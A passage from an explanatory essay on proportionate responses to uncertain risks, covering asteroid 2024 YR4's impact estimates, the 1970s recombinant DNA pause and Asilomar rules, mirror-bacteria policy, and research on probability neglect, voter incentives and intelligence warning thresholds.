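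The programme's organisation is still weak. As of May 2025, the coordination office had only one full-time civil servant. The NASA Office of Inspector General attributes this partly to competition within NASA's science directorate, where managers and scientists have tended to prefer exploration to work with a practical purpose. Two internal reviews in 2023 described the same problems, but neither led to changes in funding or staffing. NASA never released one of them because of expected resistance from its own leadership. In a Pew survey, six in ten Americans said monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, but budget projections in 2025 showed a sharp fall in funding after 2027 and no new asteroid mission after NEO Surveyor.

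Congress may give NASA more than the White House requested. The administration asked for $18.8 billion for the whole agency in 2027, down from $24.4 billion in 2026. In November, Smith (2026) reported in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* that committees in both chambers had rejected cuts of that size.

### The warning about 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 61 metres across (Farnocchia 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*). Monitoring centres in the United States and Europe soon calculated that it had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate passed 1% in late January 2025, reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.0004% by the end of that month.

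The estimated chance of an impact rose and then fell because astronomers were measuring the asteroid's path more precisely, not because the danger was growing or the earlier estimates were mistaken. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide and lies on that line, so the chance of an impact is 1.3%. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.3%, because the Earth takes up a larger share of the possible positions. When astronomers shorten the line to 100,000 km, there is roughly one chance in four that the Earth will still be on it, which would raise the estimate to 13%. Otherwise the estimate drops to zero. The average of these results is still 3.3%, so nobody could have known in advance which way the estimate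 would move.

The possible collision of asteroid 2024 YR4 with the Moon shows the same process with real figures. After ruling out an impact with Earth, astronomers still gave the asteroid about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. In February 2026, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to measure its position again (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). They describe its path by the point where it will cross a line near the Earth.

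| | Predicted crossing point | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | −269,000 km | 23,000 km |
| After February 2026 | −280,610 km | 720 km |
| Crossing points that would hit the Moon | −260,500 to −257,870 km | |

In the old figures, the points where the asteroid would hit the Moon were well within the likely range. The chance of impact was about 4%, assuming the errors followed a normal distribution. In the new figures, the nearest of those points is 28 standard deviations from the prediction, so the chance is effectively zero. The prediction moved by only half of the old standard deviation, an ordinary amount, so the 4% estimate was reasonable given the evidence astronomers had in 2025.

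### Publishing a number that will change

Astronomers had rules for announcing such a threat before they found this asteroid. NASA must notify the White House, Congress and other agencies when an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It also coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network, which issued its first notice of a possible impact on 29 January 2025. The public could follow the estimated chance of impact and the asteroid's rating on the Torino scale, which combines probability and size in a number from 0 to 10. The rating reached 3. The European Space Agency explained early on that such estimates often rise before they fall to zero. In 1976, by contrast, the CDC's vaccine advisers kept their estimates of the chance of a flu pandemic to themselves.

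The response also grew in step with the evidence. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network coordinated observations by larger telescopes as the asteroid faded, and how those made in late February showed that it was not a threat. Nobody began building a spacecraft to deflect it. At a 3.1% chance of impact, a $500 million mission that was certain to work would have been worth its cost only if the impact would have done more than $16 billion of damage, as an impact on a city might have. But a few more weeks of observation cost very little and would probably show that the mission was unnecessary, so waiting was the better choice even for someone who feared the worst.

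Waiting would have been harder to justify if the February observations had left the chance of impact at 13%. Ground-based telescopes could not see the asteroid again until 2028, which is too late to prepare a deflection before 2032, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a study that searched for the asteroid in images from 2016. DART took about six years from first funding to collision, so governments might have had to start building a spacecraft while the asteroid was still much more likely to miss than to hit. Webb can shorten such delays. Its 2026 observations settled whether the asteroid would hit the Moon, two years before ground-based telescopes could have done so.

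Withdrawn warnings will probably become more common. In 2025 another asteroid, 2025 FA22, reached a 1-in-8,300 chance of impact before further observations ruled out an impact. NEO Surveyor and the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should find far more small asteroids, many of which will soon become too faint for telescopes on the ground. de Wit and colleagues warn that astronomers may then discover asteroids faster than they can make follow-up observations. Some warnings could stay open for years unless astronomers can get time on a telescope like Webb.

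## Was the caution over recombinant DNA proportionate?

The biologists who first spliced genes had almost no data about the danger they might create. They could describe how an accident might happen, but could not say whether any step was likely. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate the chance that a known asteroid will hit the Earth.

By the early 1970s, biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at particular points and others that joined the pieces. They could insert a gene from one species into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to each other, and then put the plasmid into a bacterium. Whenever the bacterium divided, it copied the foreign gene too. Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, which was easy to grow and which biologists may have understood better than any other species, including humans, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*.

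*E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to give it DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and carry tumour genes into people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Other biologists worried about genes for toxins and antibiotic resistance. To cause an epidemic, an altered bacterium would have to escape the laboratory and either survive among the bacteria already in people's guts or pass its new gene to them. The bacteria carrying the gene would then have to make the foreign product and harm their host.

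### The pause

Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the possible hazards of recombinant DNA, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) in *Science*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee urged caution about splicing animal genes into bacteria but did not ask anyone to stop.

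The eleven signatories, including James Watson, admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

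Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. British scientists were already discussing the danger. Kornberg (1974), a biochemist at Leicester, wrote to Berg in June that he had raised it with a couple of committees. A British working party reported to Parliament the following January.

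### Matching precautions to guesses

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg later recalled that the scientists recognised the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. One scientist warned that if they did nothing, the public would turn against them and politicians would step in. The organisers had invited four non-scientists. One of them recalls, in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that their job was to explain how severely society would punish scientists if an escaped microbe hurt people. The participants therefore had reason to adopt rules to avoid punishment and political intervention as well as to prevent disease.

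Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and listed a few experiments that nobody should yet attempt.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
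|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
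| High | Work that could produce a severe hazard to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |
| Too dangerous for now | Splicing DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or toxin genes | Postponement |

The most useful idea was to combine sealed rooms with weakened bacteria. If one bacterium in a million escapes from a laboratory and one escaped bacterium in 100 million survives outside, the chance that any given bacterium does both is one in 100 trillion. A dense ten-litre culture holds about 10 trillion bacteria, so it would produce 0.1 survivors on average, while a 1,000-litre tank would produce ten. This helps explain why the scientists also postponed experiments that used more than ten litres of culture to make potentially harmful products.

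Berg and colleagues had no measurements to put into such a calculation. They wrote that little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory. They called their assignment of experiments to containment levels interim, to be revised "upward or downward", and expected the precautions to be strictest at the start.

In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which for many experiments were stricter than the scientists at Asilomar had been. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, the kind of sealed building used for germ-warfare research. They also graded the bacteria, and the middle grade required that no more than one in 100 million survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, spent more than a year building a strain that needed nutrients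 missing from the gut and could not survive bile. The strain was also hard to keep alive in the laboratory, which annoyed the people who had to use it.

### Cambridge, Congress and Britain

Scientists had written most of the NIH guidelines, and the NIH could enforce them only by withholding grants. Both facts caused trouble that summer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings. In July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work, and it later extended the halt. The city also appointed eight residents, none of whom worked in molecular biology, to study the question.

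After months of testimony, the residents recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, including a city committee to oversee it. The council made this law in February. The dispute delayed the work by about seven months, roughly as long as the worldwide pause. The residents had no stake in the research, and after studying the evidence they reached nearly the same answer as the scientists. This is some evidence that the guidelines did more than serve biologists' interests, though the residents depended on experts for most of what they knew.

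Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission with power over all gene splicing, including by private companies. Scientific societies lobbied hard against him, using new evidence that the danger was small, and he gave up his bill that autumn. No bill passed, so American companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Britain dealt with the same gap more simply. In 1976 it created the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, in which scientists sat with trade unionists, employers and representatives of the public. It made sense to give the unions a say, because laboratory staff were the people most likely to catch an altered microbe. From 1978 the law required every laboratory, public or private, to notify the authorities before doing recombinant DNA work.

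### What the risk experiments found

The Berg committee had asked for both rules and experiments on the hazards, and the experiments did the most to end the dispute. In 1975 British researchers fed volunteers K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. After decades in the laboratory, the strain was poorly suited to the human gut. It usually disappeared within days and rarely passed plasmids to other bacteria.

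In June 1977 the NIH brought about 50 scientists to Falmouth, Massachusetts, many of them specialists in infectious disease, a field with little representation at Asilomar. Some had tried to make K-12 dangerous by adding genes that harmful strains use to cause disease, but it still did not make animals ill. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported general agreement that splicing foreign DNA into K-12 could not turn it into an epidemic germ. Several participants complained that his letter gave too little space to a remaining worry, that K-12 might pass a foreign gene to hardier bacteria. Their complaint was fair. The finding covered only one strain and one kind of harm, and lobbyists were soon using it as if it applied to all strains and harms.

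In 1978, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH ran the closest test of the original fear. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. None of the mice became infected. When they injected mice with a bacterial virus carrying two joined copies of the polyoma DNA, some did become infected, but far less readily than from polyoma itself. Critics pointed out that gene splicing had created a new route of infection, but it was a very inefficient one, and wild mice already catch polyoma from each other.

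In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot remove, so an animal gene taken at random would seldom work in a bacterium. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist who had helped to organise Asilomar, devised a way for the British group to use such findings. The group would multiply three estimates: the chance that the bacterium would reach and settle in a person, the chance that the foreign gene would work there, and the chance that its product would do harm. If the first is one in a million and the others are one in a thousand each, the result is one in a trillion. If new evidence then cuts the second to one in a million, the result falls a thousandfold and the laboratory can use a lower level of containment. The estimates were still partly guesses, but with Brenner's method the group could see which of them a new experiment should change.

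The NIH loosened its guidelines in December 1978. It lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted about a third of them. It also added more non-scientists to its advisory committee. Further revisions followed, and by the early 1980s most work with E. coli K-12 needed little more than good laboratory practice.

Years of work without an outbreak also reassured people, although this was weaker evidence than the experiments. The preparedness paradox is less of a problem here than for Y2K, because regulators removed most of the precautions while research grew enormously, and the feared epidemics still did not come.

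### Three verdicts

*The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study by Katja Grace for MIRI, an institute concerned with the dangers of AI, checks the usual story that scientists saw a danger early and reduced it. They did act before anyone had fallen ill, but most recombinant DNA experiments turned out to pose little danger, so it is hard to believe that the scientists reduced it much. The question is whether the pause was a reasonable response to what proved to be a false alarm.

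Watson came to think the caution was disproportionate. He regretted signing the 1974 letter and argued that the rules wasted money and held up cancer research. His best argument was that the rules were inconsistent. Scientists had long worked with whole tumour viruses under fairly light precautions, but the NIH now required much heavier ones for pieces of the same viruses inside a feeble bacterium. Some evidence for his view already existed in 1974. Tens of millions of Americans had received polio vaccines contaminated with SV40 before 1963, and no obvious wave of cancer had followed. That made the worst fears less plausible, though a single injection is a different exposure from bacteria that might live in the gut for years.

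There is no agreed figure for the cost of the caution, but a rough estimate suggests that the pause itself was cheap. Suppose 100 laboratories each lost research worth $200,000 a year. Over the seven months from the letter to Asilomar, that comes to about $12 million, and researchers could turn to other experiments in the meantime. If the pause and the rules that came out of it halved the chance of an epidemic that would do $100 billion of damage, the pause was worth its cost as long as the chance without them was above about 0.02%, and nobody in 1974 could have shown that it was lower.

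The later rules hindered research more, as in the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard needed a P4 laboratory to work with the human gene, so it travelled to Porton Down, a British centre for research on germ warfare. A contaminated sample left the team with rat insulin instead. Genentech, a young Californian company, had already succeeded that August. It had synthesised its gene chemically, which exempted it from the strictest rules. American regulators approved the product in 1982. The rules may have affected who won, but they probably did little to delay the medicine. Cancer researchers who needed the viral DNA itself could not avoid the rules by synthesising a gene.

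The pause and the Asilomar rules were proportionate given what anyone could know in 1975. The NIH is easier to fault after June 1977, because it took another eighteen months to loosen rules for a bacterium that specialists already considered incapable of starting an epidemic. The delay was a mild overreaction, and it ended because the scientists had said from the beginning that the rules should change with the evidence.

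A different criticism is that Asilomar was too narrow. The scientists who organised it limited the agenda to accidents in their own laboratories. They deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, partly because they doubted that the meeting could reach agreement on a broader agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a secret programme that would use the same techniques to make germs deadlier. A broader agenda would hardly have stopped that programme, but the narrow one meant that the meeting dealt with the less serious danger, and that its good reputation rests on the safety of a few kinds of bacteria.

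The fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference in 2025 brought mostly friendly reassessments. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* cites the writer Eva Amsen, who found that observers still consider Asilomar a model for debating risk. Marken, who helped run an anniversary meeting, is more critical. He argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the scientists of 1975 came to equate physical containment with safety. That idea doesn't help with crops or microbes engineered for release.

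### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists have since warned that containment might not make mirror bacteria safe enough. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things almost always use just one. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of all these molecules. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life.

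WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why some biologists fear mirror life. Immune systems, and the viruses that prey on bacteria, evolved to recognise natural molecules. Mirror bacteria might evade both, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water. Most antibiotics would not work against them. Doctors might develop new treatments for people, but nobody could probably protect every threatened species.

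The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* traces concern about mirror life to a warning in *Science* in 1992. Hardly anyone followed this up until a staff member at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, suggested studying the risk. Ornes reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that in 2019 the organisation began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, including work on mirror life. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published an analysis in *Science*. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

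This is much more restrictive than Asilomar, where scientists let most work proceed while they looked for evidence of harm. The first of two good reasons for the difference is that learning from experience may be impossible. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that rules that adapt to new evidence give little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and it might be too late to contain the first successful experiment. Rowe and Martin could test their fear on mice using a weakened bacterium. Researchers can test parts of the mirror argument, such as how immune cells react to mirror proteins, but they cannot test a whole mirror bacterium without making one.

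The second reason is that the world would lose little by not making mirror bacteria. A permanent ban on gene splicing would have deprived it of insulin, vaccines and much of modern biology. The main practical use suggested for mirror bacteria is manufacturing mirror molecules, which can make long-lasting drugs, and WHO thinks chemists may be able to make enough of these molecules without the bacteria. Suppose that a ban on mirror organisms cost $1 billion in lost products and halved the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The action threshold would be 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

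Some biologists doubt the danger. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, who expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones and survive poorly. He also questions raising an alarm so long before the technology exists. He may be right about survival, as the doubters were about K-12. But given the figures above, he would have to be more than 99.998% sure to reject the ban. Warning early also seems to be an advantage, because fewer people have careers or companies to defend. WHO puts the necessary technology at least a decade away, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says 10 to 30 years.

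Scientists have largely chosen to stop working towards mirror bacteria, much as they chose to pause some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Contributors to Think Global Health knew of no remaining research that aimed to create such bacteria. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to rule out. At a roundtable whose conclusions the UK government (2025) published, experts warned that a ban on everything called "mirror life" could end useful work on single molecules. Some scientists would draw the line at building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because a working one would remove a major obstacle to a mirror cell.

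Governments have moved more slowly and in different ways. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, lists work towards mirror organisms as an example of research open to misuse in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026. It requires safeguards for such work but does not refuse to fund it. The UK government's July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), treats mirror biology as a medium- or longer-term issue to study with experts.

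The United States Government (2026) went further on 20 July, when it barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The ban appeared in a footnote to a much broader policy against research that makes germs more dangerous. Microbiologists objected to the broader policy, and their professional society said it would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. The ban on funding mirror organisms was well targeted and imposed little burden, but it was part of a policy that imposed a heavy one.

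The American policy also does not prohibit privately funded work, a weakness that Kennedy tried to correct in 1977, although institutions that take federal money must report any such research they do with other funds. The administration has said a complete ban would need a new law. As of September 2026, according to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research.

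## Why do voters and officials swing between neglect and alarm?

In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a flu that never spread. Within a few years it stopped buying flu vaccine even for the people most at risk, although the danger of a pandemic had hardly changed. Psychology partly explains such swings.

### Fear and probability

People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, and it can produce either alarm or neglect. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided nuclear catastrophe, came out the same month, so Americans could easily imagine the worst. A presidential commission expected the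 leak to cause less than one case of cancer, but Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame the public reaction for a 30-year halt to new American reactors. Orders for reactors had fallen before the accident, so fear was only part of the cause. When people can think of no example, they tend to ignore a danger, which may be one reason the search for asteroids started so late.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein focus mainly on a different effect, probability neglect. Availability distorts people's estimates of how likely a harm is, whereas probability neglect leads them to give that likelihood little weight, even if they know it, because the outcome frightens them. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The table gives the median answers.

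| Risk | Payment to avoid the smaller risk | Payment to avoid the larger risk | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 (1% chance) | $18 (99% chance) | 99 times |
| Painful electric shock | $7 (1% chance) | $10 (99% chance) | 99 times |
| Cancer, described plainly | $25 (1 in 1,000,000) | $100 (1 in 100,000) | 10 times |
| Cancer, described vividly | $200 (1 in 1,000,000) | $100 (1 in 100,000) | 10 times |

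The first two rows come from an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee. People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of $20 as to avoid a 1% chance of it, but less than one and a half times as much in the case of the shock. Zeckhauser and Sunstein then asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only that the risk was cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". A tenfold larger risk raised the median payment fourfold among students given the plain description but lowered it among those given the vivid one, although the averages in the vivid group ($212 and $250) were close. The median payment in that group was equivalent to $200 million per case of cancer avoided when the risk was one in a million, but only $10 million when it was one in 100,000.

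In a third experiment, students named the price at which they would accept a real shock. The median price for a shock that day was $50, whether the shock was certain or had only a 1% chance. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expected students to demand more for a shock a year away, because they would have longer to worry about it, but found no significant difference.

The groups of 12 to 23 students were large enough to show that prices did not rise a hundredfold with the probability, but too small to rule out a doubling. Each student also saw only one probability. A risk of one in 100,000 means little by itself, and people might respond more sensibly if they could compare it with a risk of one in a million. Probability neglect may also lead people to do too little. Those who would pay only $10 to avoid a near-certain shock were arguably underreacting, since others would pay $7 to avoid a very unlikely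 one.

### From students to governments

Zeckhauser and Sunstein believe governments neglect probability too, because they answer to frightened voters and officials have the same instincts as everyone else. They cite a law on shark attacks that Florida passed after vivid news reports in the summer of 2001, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. They also cite the Bush administration's decision that year to suspend a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which it reversed after a public outcry. By one estimate, the stricter limit would cost households 86 cents a year in the largest water districts but $163 in some of the smallest, which suggests that the smallest districts should have had a looser limit.

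Zeckhauser and Sunstein admit that it is hard to prove precautions were excessive in any one case, but they see a pattern across dozens of cases. The pattern would be more convincing if they had also counted the frightening dangers that governments handled calmly. When asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth, governments paid for more observations and waited. They could do this partly because astronomers had given them a probability and a rule for using it. Zeckhauser and Sunstein recommend a similar safeguard for regulation: a central office that compares the costs and benefits of each proposed rule using the best estimates of probability.

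Officials can also ignore probabilities without fearing the danger. The health secretary's 1976 argument for acting on any chance of a pandemic was about blame, and a calm official could have made it. The experiments therefore explain public alarm better than they explain how officials respond to it, which also depends on what voters reward and critics punish.

### What voters reward

Officials may get little credit for preventing future damage in quiet years. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with federal spending on floods, storms, fires and other natural disasters in more than 3,000 American counties. For each presidential election from 1988 to 2004, they compared each county's vote for the president's party with the money it had received over the previous three years. They controlled for disaster damage, lasting differences between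 counties and national swings in the vote.

The president's party gained votes in counties where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training, had no detectable effect on the vote. Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops.

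The federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent less than one cent, or about five cents counting grants to fire departments that were meant mostly to prepare for terrorism.

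Healy and Malhotra also estimated what this neglect costs. They found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million, while the 1% increase cost $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented $7.37 of damage within one term. Assuming that the benefit continues but loses about a third of its value each term, including the first, they put the total at about $15 per dollar.

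Many writers have since repeated the $15 figure, but it is quite uncertain. Given the statistical error in the 0.105% alone, the benefit in the first term could be from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent. Even the low figure would justify the average project. But Healy and Malhotra point out that governments may have chosen the most urgent projects first, in which case the next dollar would prevent less damage than the average one.

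It is less clear why voters did not reward preparedness. Short memories alone do not explain it, because preparedness spending in the year before an election affected their votes about as much as spending over three years. Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters are unwilling to pay for disasters that have not happened yet.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute this conclusion. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would put relief first. They also described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending on prevention won the governor more than three times as much extra support as spending on relief. Most people still favoured prevention in a second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent.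 *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a national survey experiment, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief.

Surveys make prevention look easier than it is. Gilens and colleagues described it to respondents as government spending "to prevent a future disaster", which could suggest that the spending would work, so they also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine (82%) of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of legislature-referred referendums in general. Eleven votes are too few to show that preparedness was more popular than other causes, and some followed a disaster, when support was probably at its highest.

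Both studies can be right. Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted, often without knowing what the government had spent on prevention. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent and then asked for their opinion. Voters may like prevention but rarely hear about it, whereas a relief cheque is hard to miss. An incumbent still gains nothing from building a levee that nobody notices, so the incentive to neglect prevention remains, though publicity could weaken it if this explanation is correct.

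Healy and Malhotra found weak evidence that voters reward preparedness spending when it is visible. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each for highly visible preparedness work. The Democrats, who held the presidency, improved on their previous election result by 1.9 percentage points more in those communities than elsewhere. The communities may also have differed in other ways. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention. That seems reasonable advice for officials who also make sure that voters know about the spending.

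The finding that relief wins votes has held up better. Clemens, Payson and Veuger (*Aid for Incumbents*, 2024) studied federal aid to states during the Covid-19 pandemic. States with more seats in Congress relative to their population received more money for reasons unrelated to how badly the pandemic hit them, and incumbents in statewide races did significantly better in those states. But relief does not always repair a government's reputation. The federal government sent more than $94 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the president's party still lost heavily in the next two national elections, perhaps because voters remembered the botched rescue.

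Katrina also shows how a focusing event, a sudden disaster that puts a threat on the political agenda, can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control after a campaign that cited the hurricane. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions and some repairs had been made, but these factors probably cannot explain such a large fall.

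### How blame moves the threshold for a warning

Critics blame agencies that issue warnings both for missing threats and for raising false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this accountability ping-pong. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics accused American intelligence agencies of failing to see how separate pieces of evidence fit together, and after the invasion of Iraq they accused the same agencies of drawing connections that the evidence didn't support.

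The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers explain the problem using signal detection theory, which describes how people separate real signals from noise. Suppose an agency examines 1,000 possible threats, ten of which are real, and scores each one by how alarming the evidence looks. Harmless cases average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Real threats average 1.5, with the same standard deviation. The agency's discriminability is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, which here is 1.5.

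Some harmless cases look worse than some real threats, so the agency cannot avoid mistakes. It can only choose a threshold, c, and issue a warning whenever the score is higher. If the scores follow a normal distribution, then

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

share of real threats caught = 1 − Φ(c − 1.5)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A threshold of about 1.64 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches about 44% of real threats. Lowering the threshold to about 0.52 catches about 83% but raises the false-alarm rate to 30%.

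| Discriminability | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Real threats caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Strict | 5% | 4 | 50 |
| 1.5 | Loose | 30% | 8 | 297 |
| 2.5 | Strict | 5% | 8 | 50 |

If the agency starts with the strict threshold and misses an attack, critics ask why it ignored the signs, and it lowers the threshold. It then catches twice as many threats, but only about one warning in 37 is correct, compared with one in 12 before. Critics now accuse it of issuing false alarms, and it raises the threshold again. Neither change makes the agency better at telling real threats from harmless ones.

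If better evidence or methods raised discriminability to 2.5, the agency could catch eight threats with only 50 false alarms, as the last row of the table shows. The Italian rocket specifications that the CIA declined to get in 2002 were evidence of this kind, because they could have helped identify Iraq's aluminium tubes whatever threshold the CIA used.

Either threshold can be the right one, depending on the threat. Moving from strict to loose catches about four more threats and adds about 247 false alarms, or 63 for each extra threat caught. The looser threshold is therefore better if a missed threat does more than 63 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true of a nuclear attack but not of a minor riot. In accountability ping-pong, the threshold moves according to which mistake happened last, without anyone making this comparison.

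A politician who says that no miss is ever acceptable is not making the comparison either. If the two groups of scores overlap, an agency can be sure of missing nothing only if it issues a warning about all 1,000 cases. Tetlock and Mellers suspect that some politicians prefer not to say how many misses are acceptable, because giving a number would be politically dangerous.

The history of Iraq fits the theory fairly well, because agencies that had underestimated Saddam's weapons before 1991 overestimated them in 2002. But two opposite mistakes do not prove that the threshold moved, since an agency that always kept the strict threshold in the example would still miss six threats and raise 50 false alarms. The stronger evidence is that analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons, which amounts to a very low threshold for a warning. Tetlock and Mellers say that their curves are speculative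 and that nobody knows how accurate the agencies are.

The theory also explains why Y2K spending did not swing back and forth. Managers expected blame only if a system failed, so they had reason to set a very loose threshold for acting and keep it.

### Keeping score

Agencies can protect themselves from blame by being vague. If an analyst writes that a coup "might" happen, some readers will take this to mean a 20% chance and others an 80% chance, and the analyst can claim to be right whatever happens. Tetlock and Mellers want analysts to give numerical probabilities for clearly defined events, so that agencies can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

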